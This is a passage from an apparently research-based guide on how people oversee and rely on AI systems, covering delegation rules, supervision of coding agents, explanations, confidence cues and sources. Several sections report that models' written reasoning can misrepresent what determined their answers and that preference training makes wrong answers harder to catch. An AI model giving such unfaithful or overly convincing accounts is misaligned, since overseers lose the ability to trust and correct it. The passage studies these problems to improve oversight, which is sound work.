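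Some participants then did a tutorial that showed them the correct answers to four more questions and explained their mistakes. On the next six questions, those who had guessed too high improved from 46 to 51 per cent, which could be chance. Those who had guessed too low fell from 73 to 55 per cent. He et al. suggest that the tutorial made the second group feel superior to the AI. But people chosen for an unusually good first round tend to do worse in the next one anyway, and comparing the two rounds cannot separate these explanations.

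*Towards Effective Human-AI Collaboration* (He, 2025), a dissertation that includes this experiment, concludes more broadly that people can rely too little on an AI because they misjudge their own competence, and too much because they misjudge the AI's.

Working with an AI may make people overrate their results. *Beyond the Steeper Curve* (2026) describes a study by Fernandes and colleagues in which AI help raised people's scores by about 3 points, but they overestimated their performance by about 4. A caseworker who sees only the joint result cannot tell how much of it is her own work. She can find out by answering the office's test questions before she looks at the assistant's answers and keeping a separate score for each type of question.

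### Deciding in advance which cases to delegate

When there are too many cases to judge one by one, people can set rules for which ones the model handles alone. Lai and colleagues call this conditional delegation. In their 2022 experiment, 240 online participants wrote rules for reporting toxic comments, each based on a single word. For three-quarters of the participants, the system would report a comment if it contained the word and a model judged it toxic. The other participants' rules reported every comment containing the word, without using the model.

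The researchers measured precision, the share of reported comments that really were toxic. Delegation rules were more precise than either the model alone or the simpler rules on Wikipedia comments, which resembled the training data. On Reddit comments, which did not resemble it, they were more precise than the model alone but no more precise than the simpler rules. The model alone performed poorly on Reddit. Even when it reported only comments it rated at least 93 per cent likely to be toxic, about two in five were not toxic.

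A good delegation rule identifies cases that the model handles well, which need not be the most obvious ones. One of the more useful rules for Wikipedia was to delegate comments containing the word "you". The model was good at telling personal attacks from ordinary uses of the word, though it would be absurd to report every comment that contains it.

The housing office could let the assistant add up rent arrears without a check on each file, but have a person apply the town's allocation rules. Staff would not have to judge the assistant's reliability every time. They would still need to check a random sample of the totals, because otherwise nobody would notice if the assistant began making mistakes.

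### Supervising an agent

An AI agent carries out a task over many steps, and may run commands, edit files or send messages. Its user has to choose what it may do without asking (permissions), where it must stop for approval (checkpoints) and when to interrupt it. Most of the evidence comes from users of coding agents.

Anthropic's *Agentic coding and persistent returns to expertise* (2026) analyses about 400,000 sessions with its coding agent, Claude Code. Users made about 70 per cent of the decisions about what to do, but only 20 per cent of those about how to do it. Sessions whose users showed at least intermediate knowledge of the task ended in verified success 28 to 33 per cent of the time, compared with 15 per cent for novices. An AI model rated both knowledge and success from the transcripts, so the two ratings may not be fully independent.

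With experience, people seem to approve fewer individual steps and interrupt more. According to Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026), new users let Claude Code run without manual approval in about 20 per cent of sessions, while those with around 750 sessions did so in over 40 per cent. Interruptions rose from 5 to about 9 per cent of turns. Some of the difference may arise because people who keep using the tool differ from those who stop. Users most often interrupted to supply missing technical context or corrections (32 per cent), so many interruptions probably dealt with gaps in the model's data.

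Users cannot count on an agent to ask when something is unclear. In *SWE-chat*, a study of sessions that open-source programmers had agreed to share, Claude Code asked for clarification in only about 3 per cent of turns, while users interrupted it or objected to its work on half of their prompts (Baumann, Padmakumar and colleagues, 2026). Anthropic had found that questions were more frequent, especially on complex tasks. The two studies covered different users and periods, which may explain some of the difference.

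Misunderstandings prompt more interventions than dangerous actions do. Wu, Wermke and colleagues (2026) surveyed 203 developers for *From Delegation to Action Approval*. Of these, 65 per cent said they intervened because the agent had misunderstood the task or was heading in the wrong direction, 51 per cent because it had changed more than they asked, and 34 per cent because of risky or destructive commands.

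People who carefully review an agent's finished work do not always review its actions carefully. Among developers who closely reviewed most or all of the agent's code, 61 per cent often approved at least one type of action without a close look, compared with 67 per cent of other developers. This difference could be due to chance. Developers who knew of security or privacy problems with agents were more likely to approve actions this way than those who did not (70 against 43 per cent). These figures do not measure mistakes, since quickly approving a familiar, harmless action can be sensible.

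Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) reports an experiment in which 1,053 paid testers worked with the agent, and the company replaced one permission request in each session with a clearly dangerous command. The testers refused the command 13.6 per cent of the time. The refusal rate fell from about 17 per cent early in a session to about 5 per cent after 50 or more requests. Under the checking rule, each request was then worth much less, because the share of errors caught had fallen by more than two-thirds.

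An automated check blocked 89 per cent of the same commands. A company ran this test on its own product, with testers who were not working on their own projects, and the announcement gives no false-alarm rate for either the testers or the check. Still, the result suggests that software can screen for plainly destructive commands better than a tired user can, though it does not show that software can detect a misunderstanding about what the user wants.

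A plan is a better place to look for such misunderstandings. Anthropic reports that users reject 39 per cent of the plans Claude Code presents for approval, but only 3 per cent of individual permission requests. This may be because plans contain more to object to, but they also let the user correct an assumption before the agent acts on it.

Wu and colleagues asked developers what would persuade them to give agents more freedom. Two-thirds of the answers mentioned reliability, and 59 per cent asked for limits on what the agent can do, a clear view of what it is doing, or a way to undo it. The housing office could apply the same ideas to an agent that ranks applicants and writes to them. It could let the agent read files and draft letters freely, but not delete records. Before ranking anyone, the agent would stop and state which files it will use, what it means by "need" and how it will break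 ties, so that the caseworker could check for gaps in data, concepts and viewpoint at once. It would stop again before sending an offer, while the office can still correct the draft, because a flat is hard to take back.

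## Designing explanations that expose a mismatch

An explanation is information about why a model gives an answer, or why the answer might be right. An agent that states its definition of need before it ranks anyone is giving one kind of explanation. Developers can add other kinds to most models, hoping that users will notice when a model lacks a fact, uses a different concept or follows other priorities. A well-known early experiment gave some support to this hope.

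*Why Should I Trust You?* (2016), by Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin, introduced LIME, a method that estimates how much each part of an input affected a model's answer. For a photograph, LIME repeatedly hides different patches, records how the prediction changes, and fits a simple formula to those changes. The explanation shows the patches with the most weight in the formula.

To test the method, the researchers deliberately built a bad model for telling wolves from huskies. They trained it on 20 photographs in which every wolf stood in snow and no husky did, so it learned to label a photograph "wolf" when it contained snow. They then showed ten of its predictions to 27 graduate students who had taken a course in machine learning. Eight predictions were right, but the model had labelled a husky in snow as a wolf and a wolf without snow as a husky. Before seeing any explanations, 10 students trusted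 the model to work in the real world, and 12 suggested that it might be using the snow. After they saw the same photographs with LIME's explanations, 3 trusted it and 25 mentioned the snow.

The study was small, and it had no comparison group that looked at the photographs twice without explanations, so some students may have grown suspicious simply because the researchers repeated their questions. The students also had useful knowledge, since they had learned that models can pick up accidental patterns and knew that snow is not part of a wolf.

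In a second test, which needed no technical training, Ribeiro and colleagues asked online workers to choose between two models that sorted texts about Christianity from texts about atheism. On texts from the same collection as the training data, the first model was right 94.0 per cent of the time and the second 88.6 per cent. On newly collected websites, the first was right 57.3 per cent of the time and the second 69.0 per cent, because the first relied more on clues, such as authors' names, that were useful only in the old collection. Workers who saw which words had influenced each model were good at choosing the second, despite its lower score on the original collection.

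### What each kind of explanation could show

In both tests, people compared an explanation with what they already knew about the subject. The caseworker would have to do the same with any explanation of the assistant's ranking:

| Kind of explanation | What she might see | Gap it could expose | What she must already know |
|---|---|---|---|
| Highlighted inputs | Income stands out and rent arrears barely register | Concept | That income is a poor guide to eviction |
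| Similar training examples | Five past applications, all from families | Data | That a single man's case differs in ways that matter |
| What would change the answer | The man would overtake the couple if he had a child | Viewpoint | How much weight the office gives to children |
| Written rationale | "Low income, two children", with no mention of a threat of eviction | Any of the three | The letter, the office's definition and its priorities |
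| Reasoning trace (the model's steps towards an answer) | A step that assumes the man's tenancy is secure | Mainly data | That the assumption is false |

The matches in the table are not exact. Labeled training examples can also expose a concept gap, for instance when every past file marked "high need" belongs to a poor household and none to a household facing eviction. Showing which changes would alter the answer can do the same, if a lower income would move the man up the list but an eviction notice would not.

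Missing information is harder to see than misused information. Highlighting can only mark what the model received, so it can't show that the landlord's letter is missing. The caseworker has to remember the letter and notice that it isn't there. Explanations of what would change an answer can also miss the problem, because they usually show only one or two of many possible changes, and those may not be the revealing ones. Letting people try their own changes may not help either, as it did not make them more accurate in Liu and colleagues' court tasks.

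### Clinicians and image explanations

Clinicians ought to know which parts of a chest X-ray matter, so they might seem well placed to use highlighting. University of Michigan's *Clinicians could be fooled by biased AI, despite explanations* describes an experiment that Sarah Jabbour and colleagues published in *JAMA* in 2023. In it, 457 hospital physicians, nurse practitioners and physician assistants read about patients with acute respiratory failure and judged how likely pneumonia, heart failure and chronic obstructive pulmonary disease were as causes.

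The full set of cases included two without AI, three with predictions from a reasonably accurate model and three with predictions from a model that the researchers had trained to be biased. One biased model, for example, gave a high likelihood of pneumonia whenever the patient was 80 or older. The researchers randomly assigned 226 clinicians to see heat maps of the areas of the X-ray behind each prediction, while 231 saw the predictions alone. Without AI, the clinicians' accuracy was 73.0 per cent. The AI changed it as follows:

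| Help from the AI | Change in accuracy | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| Accurate model | +2.9 points | +0.5 to +5.2 |
| Accurate model with heat maps | +4.4 points | +2.0 to +6.9 |
| Biased model | −11.3 points | −15.5 to −7.2 |
| Biased model with heat maps | −9.1 points | −13.2 to −4.9 |

With the biased models, the heat maps recovered only 2.3 points (interval −2.7 to 7.2). They may therefore have had no effect, and even a recovery of 7.2 points would not have undone the harm. Yet some of the heat maps highlighted plainly irrelevant features, such as low bone density in patients over 80.

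The results probably differ from those of the husky test for several reasons. A student only had to see that snow is not an animal, but a clinician had to infer low bone density from a highlighted area of bone, infer old age from the low density, and then suspect that the model was using age as a shortcut. Jabbour comments that clinicians have to understand both the explanation and what it is communicating. The students also knew their job was to judge the model, while the clinicians were trying to diagnose a patient.

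Users may not look more closely at explanations when the advice is dangerous. Nagendran, Festor and colleagues (2024), in *Eye tracking insights into physician behaviour with safe and unsafe explainable AI*, had 19 intensive-care physicians wear eye-tracking glasses in a simulated ward with a mannequin as the patient. The physicians chose doses of fluid and of a drug that raises blood pressure. They then saw a safe or unsafe AI recommendation and could change their doses. Beside the recommendation, the screen showed four explanations at once, including similar training examples and the most important features.

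The physicians looked at the AI screen 962 times on average when the advice was unsafe and 704 times when it was safe. Nearly all the extra looks went to the recommendation. Each explanation drew about 94 looks with unsafe advice and 75 with safe advice, a difference that could be due to chance in such a small study. The physicians apparently noticed that something was wrong, but there is no sign that they turned to the explanations to find out what. Because everyone saw all four explanations, the study cannot show whether any of them improved the prescriptions.

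The physicians' opinions of the explanations did not match their behaviour. They rated the explanations 3.2 out of 4 for usefulness overall, but the training examples only 1.4. Yet the training examples attracted the most attention of the four explanations, after adjustment for the area each took up.

*Which explainable AI methods in medical imaging are clinically impactful?* (Ud Din, Kemna and colleagues, 2026), a review of 51 studies in which clinicians evaluated explanations, also reports fairly good results for training examples. In several of the studies, explanations that used examples or named concepts were associated with improvements in both clinicians' opinions and objective measures. Highlighting more often improved their opinions, but its effects on their decisions were less clear. Ud Din and colleagues call the evidence methodologically fragile, so it does not establish that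 examples are better, though it does suggest that a hospital should not choose an explanation by asking staff which one they like.

### Written reasons from language models

Language models usually explain their answers without being asked. In *Fostering Appropriate Reliance on Large Language Models*, Kim, Vaughan and colleagues (2025) tested how such explanations affect reliance. They gave 308 people eight difficult factual questions with two possible answers each, along with prepared answers from a fictional assistant called Theta. Half of Theta's answers were wrong, and answers came with or without an explanation and with or without links to sources. Participants could open the links but could not search the web.

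| What came with the answer | Agreed when Theta was right | Agreed when Theta was wrong | Participants' overall accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 67.2% | 78.2% | 44.5% |
| Explanation | 78.2% | 82.8% | 47.7% |
| Sources | 73.4% | 68.2% | 52.6% |
| Explanation and sources | 79.9% | 76.9% | 51.5% |

The researchers had chosen questions that most people in a pilot study got wrong, which is probably why participants found Theta's wrong answers so believable. Explanations increased agreement with right answers by 11 points and with wrong answers by about 5, but Kim and colleagues report that the difference was not significant. Sources raised agreement with right answers and lowered it with wrong ones.

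Explanations also made people less inclined to ask follow-up questions. When Theta was wrong and gave no explanation or sources, participants wanted to ask one 65 per cent of the time. When it gave an explanation, that fell to 28 per cent, and their confidence rose from 4.9 to 5.5 out of 7. A persuasive explanation can discourage users from asking the question that would have exposed the mismatch.

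Three of the 12 explanations for wrong answers contained a contradiction that exposed the error. For example, Theta answered "yes" when asked whether more than two-thirds of South America's people live in Brazil, but then put Brazil's population at about 213 million and the continent's at about 430 million, a share of roughly half. Participants followed wrong answers 69.7 per cent of the time when the explanation contradicted itself and 83.3 per cent of the time when it was consistent.

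Contradictions therefore helped, but more than two-thirds of people still accepted an answer whose own numbers disproved it. The researchers did not assign the contradictions at random, and the contradictions arose in only three questions, which may have differed from the others in other ways. None of the explanations for correct answers contained a contradiction, so the experiment cannot show how often one would lead people to reject a correct answer.

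The source links seemed to help, but 189 of the 308 participants never opened one. When Theta was wrong, those who opened a source answered correctly 37.0 per cent of the time, compared with 24.2 per cent for those who had sources but didn't open any. People who open links may be more careful anyway, and even they were wrong most of the time.

Experts may get more from written reasoning. In *The effect of medical explanations from large language models on diagnostic accuracy*, Spitzer, Hendriks and colleagues (2026) asked 101 American radiologists to diagnose 20 cases each. One group worked alone. The others received GPT-4's diagnosis with little or no explanation, a list of five possible diagnoses with short justifications, or step-by-step reasoning. The step-by-step group was right 12.2 percentage points more often than the group without AI. The gains from the plain diagnosis (5.0 points)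 and the list (2.5 points) could be due to chance.

Spitzer and colleagues conclude that reasoning helps physicians to identify and correct the model's errors, but their figures only partly support this. Radiologists who saw step-by-step reasoning followed a wrong diagnosis about 30 per cent of the time. Those who saw the plain diagnosis followed a wrong one 25 to 31 per cent of the time, depending on whether its brief explanation was right. Those who saw the list followed a wrong first choice 63 to 80 per cent of the time. GPT-4 was also right more often when it reasoned step by step (80 per cent) than when it gave a plain diagnosis (75 per cent), so some of the benefit may have come from better advice. The reasoning still had an advantage in a statistical analysis that allowed for this, but it had no significant advantage in the cases where every format was equally right or wrong.

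### Reading a model's reasoning

The format of a model's reasoning may affect whether people find mistakes in it. In *Do Reasoning Representations Help Humans Evaluate LLM Outputs?*, Lim, Shin and Hong (2026) had GPT-5 solve arithmetic, factual and logic problems in six formats. They planted a single error in some solutions and asked 50 people to find the faulty step, if there was one.

| Format | Preferred overall | Flagged an error in a correct solution | Found the planted error |
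|---|---|---|---|
| Direct answer | 6% | 12.5% | 60.0% |
| Plain steps | 22% | 7.7% | 95.5% |
| Plain steps, chosen by majority from several attempts | 0% | 12.5% | 73.2% |
| Plan, then solution | 26% | 19.2% | 57.1% |
| Series of smaller problems | 22% | 20.8% | 90.5% |
| General template, then solution | 14% | 17.4% | 52.2% |

The most popular format, a plan followed by a solution, was one of the worst for finding errors. Plain steps were best for both finding errors and avoiding false alarms. When Lim and colleagues asked which format best supported critical evaluation, participants most often chose the series of smaller problems, which produced the most false alarms.

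The false-alarm rates are uncertain, however. At most 50 people judged each format, some with a planted error and some without, so the gap between the best and worst rates may reflect the answers of only three or four people. The differences in finding errors are larger and less likely to be chance. But the researchers planted errors in the factual problems for only two of the formats, so the test was not exactly the same for every format.

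The solutions in that study averaged fewer than four steps. A reasoning model can produce dozens of steps or more than a hundred, and it may abandon an approach and return to it later. Chen, Sritharan and colleagues (2026), in *When the Chain Breaks*, asked nine experienced users to look for errors in one such trace. The users complained that it was long and repetitive, and some could not connect conclusions to premises after the model revised its earlier statements. A reader has to remember which assumptions still apply. Many commercial products avoid the problem by summarising or hiding the steps, but a summary may omit the assumption the user needed to see.

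Chen and colleagues built a tool that divides a reasoning trace into steps, links each conclusion to its premises and flags suspect steps. In one example, a model calculates how long ago the Hubble Space Telescope was launched by subtracting 1992 from 2025. The result follows from the premise, so a check of the logic would pass it. Only a check against outside sources reveals that the launch was in 1990. Sixteen people who tried the tool said in interviews that it was helpful, but interviews don't measure how many errors it would help people catch. The tool also flags a claim when sources conflict or when its search finds none, so it will produce some false alarms.

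Even a flawless trace may not reflect what produced the answer. Lim and colleagues cite a 2023 study by Turpin and colleagues showing that a model's written reasoning can misrepresent the factors that determined its answer. The assistant might write three paragraphs about rent arrears even though the couple's income determined the order. The caseworker could then approve the reasoning and miss the concept gap, unless she changed the arrears and asked again, as in the test with borderline files.

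### Measuring whether reasons help people catch errors

Zhu, Truong and colleagues (2026), in *Justified or Just Convincing?*, propose a measure called error verifiability. It starts with a reader who judges whether a model's answers are right without seeing any justification. This sorts the answers into four groups: wrong answers that the reader accepts, wrong answers that the reader rejects, right answers that the reader rejects, and right answers that the reader accepts. For each group, let a, b, c and d be the share that a reader judges correctly with the justification in view. The measure is their average:

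Error verifiability = (a + b + c + d) ÷ 4

The score gives four groups equal weight, so a model cannot score well just by being right most of the time. Someone who accepts every answer scores (0 + 0 + 1 + 1) ÷ 4 = 0.5, even if the model is right 90 per cent of the time. A score of 1 means that readers who see the justifications always judge correctly.

In a small study, 19 undergraduates judged answers to competition mathematics problems. They were right 83.6 per cent of the time with the answer alone and 80.9 per cent with the model's justification. Language models doing the same task were right 55.0 per cent of the time when they judged the answer alone without first working through the problem, 84.8 per cent with the justification, and 85.0 per cent when they judged the answer alone after reasoning. Justifications therefore seem to help mainly readers who can't check an answer themselves.

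The rest of the study replaced human readers with language models, whose judgements agreed only moderately with the students', so the results are less certain for people. Further training raised one model's accuracy on school mathematics by up to 56 points but hardly changed its verifiability. Training on people's preferences made its errors harder to catch. Before that stage, the justification helped readers spot 72 per cent of the wrong answers they would otherwise have accepted, but afterwards the figure fell to 60 per cent. Across seven models, the more accurate tended to have lower verifiability.

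Zhu and colleagues suggest that preference training makes wrong answers sound more convincing. Alternatively, a stronger model's remaining mistakes may be on harder problems, where anyone would struggle to spot them. Both may be true, and either would be a problem for users who hope a better model will be easier to check.

The researchers then rewrote the justifications without changing the answers. Simpler language, numbered steps and a more professional style reduced verifiability on school mathematics, and more cautious wording made almost no difference. Adding information improved verifiability. For mathematics, the researchers compared each solution with several alternatives and marked the points of disagreement, which raised the score by 0.02 to 0.08. For factual questions, a stronger model checked each claim and labelled the doubtful ones, which raised the score by 0.03 to 0.09. The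 caseworker could imitate the first method by asking for the same ranking in several new conversations and checking where the reasons differ.

### When checking is cheap

These results fit the argument of *In Search of Verifiability* (Fok and Weld, 2023) that an explanation improves a decision only to the extent that it helps the user verify the answer. The paper's clearest example is a maze. If an AI reports only that there is a way through, the user has to trust it or solve the maze. If it also draws the path, the user can see within seconds whether the path crosses a wall. The user then has to solve only the mazes where the AI's path fails, so the user and the AI together can do better than either alone, even if the AI is less accurate than the user.

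The same kind of explanation can be easy to verify in one task and useless in another. If an AI says that Albert Einstein was born in Ulm and highlights a sentence from a trusted encyclopaedia stating this, the user can confirm the answer from the highlighted words alone. If it calls a film review positive and highlights praise for the special effects, the review may still end by calling the film terrible. Fok and Weld describe such an answer as plausible but wrong. An AI can also be right for the wrong reason, and a user who spots the bad reason may reject a good answer.

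Fok and Weld sorted 29 results from earlier studies by whether the explanation allowed verification. All five results with verifiable explanations showed synergy. Twenty-one of the other 24 did not, and in the remaining three, people did as well when shown only the AI's answer and confidence. However, Fok and Weld decided which explanations counted as verifiable, and they could see the results when they did so.

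Later studies mostly support them. A contradiction in Theta's numbers was easy to check, and it lowered reliance on wrong answers. Clearer prose gave Zhu's readers nothing new to check, and it did not help. The mathematics students could do without the justification, which shows that checking has to take little effort compared with working out the answer. Spitzer's radiologists are harder to classify. They could compare each step with the scan, which may count as easy verification, but the study did not establish that this was how the reasoning helped.

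In the husky test, seeing that a model relies on snow gives the user a reason to distrust it on every photograph, but doesn't verify whether the animal in one photograph is a wolf. The test therefore lies outside the argument, and Fok and Weld treat this use of explanations as separate. It matters a great deal for concept gaps, because they affect many cases at once. Explanations may also teach people about a model over time, particularly if those people learn the right answers, as Berger and colleagues' analysis suggested.

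Differences in viewpoint are a more serious difficulty. Drawing on research on human groups, Fok and Weld distinguish tasks with a demonstrably correct answer from judgemental tasks, in which success means reaching agreement. They accept that an explanation cannot verify the answer to a judgemental task. Deciding whether families should come before people who have waited longer is a judgemental task.

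The caseworker can, however, check which priority the assistant applied. Suppose it says it counts each child as two years of waiting when applicants are in equal need. The couple have two children and have waited about half a year, so their total is about 4.5 years, compared with the man's three. If she adds two years to his waiting time, he should overtake them. If he doesn't, the assistant did not follow its stated rule. If he does, she knows more about what the rule is, and the office can decide whether it wants it.

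Fok and Weld conclude that for a single decision, it matters less whether an explanation is faithful to the model's actual process. A path through a maze, for example, is useful however the AI found it. But when the user wants to know whether the AI's priorities differ from their own, the explanation has to reflect the actual process. An appealing argument for putting families first doesn't help the user if the assistant was really following something else.

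An interface could show two rankings side by side, one with families first and one with the longest-waiting first, and mark the applicants who change places. The caseworker would then see, without relying on the assistant's own account, that the man's place depends on a choice of priority, and which other applicants that choice affects. Fok and Weld mention a related design that presents evidence for and against several options instead of recommending one.

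## Designing confidence signals, sources, wording and pauses

Explanations take time to read, so designers also use smaller cues. An interface can show the model's confidence, link to its sources, show several answers side by side, describe a case instead of recommending an action, or make the user wait before seeing an answer. Most experiments on these cues test whether people become better at rejecting wrong answers, but seldom whether they can tell if an error came from a difference in data, concepts or viewpoint.

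### Confidence figures and hedged wording

A language model assigns probabilities to possible words as it writes, and developers can use these to estimate how likely an answer is to be right. Users normally see only the text. Steyvers, Tejeda and colleagues tested how much of this information reaches users in *What Large Language Models Know and What People Think They Know* (2024). In the first experiment, 122 people each saw 40 answers from one of three models, with the model's usual explanation, and estimated the chance that each answer was right.

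The researchers then took pairs of answers, one right and one wrong, and counted how often the right one had received the higher confidence. Guessing would score 0.5 and perfect judgement would score 1. The models' internal confidence scored between 0.75 and 0.78, but the participants scored only about 0.6. On multiple-choice questions, the participants also overestimated the models' accuracy.

In a second experiment, 179 other people saw explanations that gave the model's confidence as "sure", "somewhat sure" or "not sure". These words strongly affected people's confidence in the answer. Longer explanations also made people more confident, but no better at telling right answers from wrong ones.

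Steyvers and colleagues next looked only at judgements in which the wording happened to match the model's internal confidence. In this subset, people were better at estimating the models' accuracy and recognising wrong answers, but their own answers did not improve. Most participants lacked specialist knowledge. When they departed from the model's answer, they were right 33 per cent of the time, compared with 39 per cent for the model on the same questions.

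Confidence signals are also limited because even a well-calibrated model may not reliably separate its right answers from its wrong ones. *Hallucinations Undermine Trust; Metacognition is a Way Forward* (2026) distinguishes knowing how often a model is wrong from knowing which of its answers are wrong. It gives the example of a well-calibrated model that gets 25 per cent of its answers wrong. Withholding the least confident answers until only 5 per cent of the rest are wrong would also remove more than half of the right ones. Out of 100 answers, a user would be left with about two wrong answers and fewer than 38 of the original 75 right ones.

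A model's stated confidence may differ from its internal probabilities. *Reported Confidence in LLMs Tracks Commitment More Than Correctness* (2026) asked models to rate from 0 to 100 how likely their answers were to be correct. The ratings reflected the model's commitment to an answer more than whether the answer was right.

Users also disagree about what a confidence figure means. Warren, Eser and colleagues (2026), in *When Should I Trust This?*, interviewed eight people who used chatbots. Some read a percentage as the chance that the answer was right, others as the share of the answer that was accurate, or the share that came from the cited source. One thought high confidence meant the system had already checked the answer, so there was no need to check it again. Several changed their interpretation during the interview.

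The same researchers then showed 5,151 American adults one chatbot answer each, about gardening, mathematics or medicine. The answer was right or wrong, and appeared with a confidence label, a percentage, source icons, a combination of sources and confident or cautious wording, or no cue. Confidence and source cues had small effects on people's impressions of the chatbot, but these effects disappeared once participants learned whether the answer was right. People were sceptical of medical answers whichever cue they saw. The experiment measured trust and perceived accuracy, so it doesn't show whether the cues would improve people's decisions.

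More detailed confidence displays have not worked better. In *Not All Uncertainty Is Equal*, Villavicencio, Pan and Wang (2026) gave 192 people eight difficult medical questions along with a model's answers, half of which were wrong. One group saw no information about uncertainty. The other three groups saw one score for the whole answer, a score for each step of the argument, or shading on individual words.

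| Display | Agreed with the model | Participants' accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 67.4% | 65.7% |
| One score | 65.7% | 61.7% |
| Score for each step | 66.9% | 64.6% |
| Shaded words | 73.0% | 64.8% |

Shaded words made people agree with the model more, with no sign that the extra agreement was limited to right answers. Scores for each step reduced the average number of link clicks recorded per question from 0.56 to 0.32, apparently because people treated the display as a substitute for checking. None of the differences in accuracy was statistically significant. The displays also calculated uncertainty differently, so the level of detail may not be the only reason for the differences. A word can receive a low probability because the model could have used a synonym, even when the fact is certain.

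A few badly wrong confidence figures can have a lasting effect on users' trust. Dhuliawala, Zouhar and colleagues (2023), in *A Diachronic Perspective on User Trust in AI under Uncertainty*, had people bet up to 10 cents on whether a simulated AI had answered correctly. The AI's confidence was informative for most of the 60 questions, but one group saw five confidently wrong answers in a row after the tenth question. That group bet 5 cents on average, compared with 7 in a control group, and afterwards earned 4.0 cents per question instead of 5.2. By the last 20 questions of a follow-up experiment, people who had seen five such answers were judging the AI's answers nearly as well as the control group, but they still bet less.

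Confidence figures can reveal some data gaps, such as a question that the training text barely covers. They are less likely to reveal a missing fact when nothing in the input hints at it. The housing assistant may give a high confidence figure for a tenancy being secure because nothing on the form suggests otherwise.

Confidence figures are worse at revealing a concept gap. If the assistant says it is 95 per cent sure that the couple are in greater need, it may be right about who has the lower income, but the caseworker would read the figure as a statement about eviction. With a viewpoint gap, the figure means little, because nothing could show whether an assistant that is "90 per cent sure" that families should come first is well calibrated. An interface should therefore attach a confidence figure to a particular factual claim and state what the figure measures. Even then, the card experiments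 described earlier showed that people can struggle to use an accurate figure that does not align with their own confidence.

### Sources that users can inspect

Sources give the user something to check besides the model's stated confidence. If the assistant quotes an allocation rule with its date, the caseworker can check whether the rule is still in force. If it also quotes the definition of "need" it used, she may notice that hers is different. If all its sources are family charities, the answer may reflect their viewpoint. But public sources will not mention private documents such as the landlord's letter.

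Language models often refer to outside authority without giving a source. *Signals, Evidence, and Context* (Biswas and Lin, 2026) analysed 489,283 exchanges with deployed assistants, mainly ChatGPT, Gemini, Grok and Perplexity. Each exchange consisted of an answer and the user's next message. The analysis concentrated on the 368,644 exchanges in which the answer contained a checkable claim or recommendation and the user responded to it.

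In 31.9 per cent of these qualifying exchanges, the answer referred to an outside authority such as research, reports or experts, but only 1.33 per cent gave a web address. In a small check, only about two-thirds of the answers that the detection software flagged actually referred to an authority. Correcting for this lowers the first figure to about 21 per cent, which is still about 16 times the share with a web address. An answer that begins "According to official guidance" may sound as if it has a source without giving the user a link to open.

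The comparison probably understates how many sources users saw, because the exported records do not always preserve links shown on screen. Perplexity, a search service that routinely displays its sources, had explicit addresses in only 0.5 per cent of its recorded answers. Of its recorded answers with a phrase resembling a citation, 39.8 per cent contained no source.

Users questioned or disputed 28.7 per cent of the answers in the qualifying exchanges. Questioning meant asking for evidence or confirmation, as in "Are you sure?", and disputing meant offering a correction or objection. In the most sceptical tenth of conversations with at least five qualifying exchanges, users questioned or disputed more than 70 per cent of the answers. Such conversations were more common in technical help than in writing.

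Users asked more questions and raised more objections after answers with links than after answers without them. Links may help people find problems, or assistants may provide links mostly when a user is already doubtful or the subject is contentious. Logs alone are not enough to distinguish these explanations.

The 28.7 per cent does not measure how many answers people doubted or checked, because someone who silently looks up the answer and then continues the conversation counts as having accepted it, and someone who gives up and leaves is not counted at all. In a survey of 1,000 American chatbot users by Warren and colleagues, looking up more information online was among the most common ways of checking an answer. The logs do not record these searches or whether anyone opened a link. Biswas and Lin also did not assess whether the answers were correct, so they cannot tell how often users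 were right to object. An AI model sorted the users' messages, and one person reviewed only a sample of those it had labelled as questions or disputes, so the researchers don't know how many questions and disputes it missed.

People may not use the sources they are given. In Kim and colleagues' experiment, described in the previous section, source links reduced agreement with wrong answers, but most participants never opened one. The people Warren's team interviewed preferred an excerpt beside the claim it supported, which takes less effort to check than a link to a long page. Excerpts should help most with data gaps, but the interviews measured only preferences. An excerpt can also mislead if the next sentence on the page contains an exception.

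### Describing a case instead of telling the user what to do

An assistant can tell the caseworker to offer the flat to the couple, or it can tell her only that the couple have the lower income and leave her to decide what to do with that information. *Mitigating the impact of biased artificial intelligence in emergency decision-making* (Adam, Balagopalan and colleagues, 2022) reports an experiment on how much this difference matters when the model is biased.

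The participants were 438 clinicians and 516 people without clinical expertise. Each read eight summaries of calls to a fictional crisis line, each about a man having a mental health emergency, and chose whether to send medical help or the police. Participants were told to call the police only if the man might turn violent. The researchers randomly varied whether each summary described the man as Black or white, and whether it mentioned that he was Muslim.

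One group decided without AI. The others had advice from a version of GPT-2, an early language model. The researchers had trained one version to suggest the police more often for Black and Muslim men, and the other version did not have that bias. The advice was worded as either an instruction ("our model thinks you should call for police help") or a description ("our model has flagged this call for risk of violence"). In the descriptive format, no flag appeared when the model favoured medical help.

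The table gives odds ratios for calling the police. A value of 1 means the man's race or religion made no difference. A value of 1.5 would raise a 40 per cent chance of a call to 50 per cent.

| Advice | Clinicians, Black men | Clinicians, Muslim men | Others, Black men | Others, Muslim men |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.84 | 0.85 | 1.10 | 0.73 |
| Biased instruction | 1.54 | 1.49 | 1.55 | 1.72 |
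| Biased description | 1.12 | 0.79 | 1.02 | 0.83 |

Only the four ratios for biased instructions differed from 1 by more than chance would explain. Clinical experience did not protect people from these instructions. Some of the uncertainty ranges for instructions and descriptions overlap, so the table alone is not enough to show that the wording made the difference. The clearest evidence that it did is how closely people followed the biased model. An instruction to call the police multiplied the odds that clinicians did so by 2.82, while a flag had no clear effect (0.87). For the other participants, the figures were 3.82 for an instruction and 0.99 for a flag.

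Descriptions also weakened the influence of the unbiased model. Its instructions multiplied the odds of calling the police by 2.74 for clinicians and 2.87 for non-clinicians, while its descriptions multiplied them by only 1.57 and 1.18. The increase for non-clinicians given descriptions could be due to chance. The study did not score decisions as right or wrong, so it cannot show whether people missed useful advice. But the results suggest that using descriptions to protect people from bad advice will also make them follow good advice less.

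This design suits cases where the model's viewpoint differs from the user's because it separates the prediction from the decision. Sending medical staff to a violent patient may endanger the staff, while sending police to a non-violent patient may endanger the patient. An instruction to call the police includes a judgement about how to weigh these risks, whereas a flag leaves that judgement to the user, who still has to find out what the model counts as "violence".

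A description can still favour one side through what it leaves out, as the death penalty answer did. Warning users that the assistant is biased is unlikely to solve this. In the writing experiments described earlier, such warnings did not stop slanted suggestions from shifting people's opinions.

### Making people think before they accept an answer

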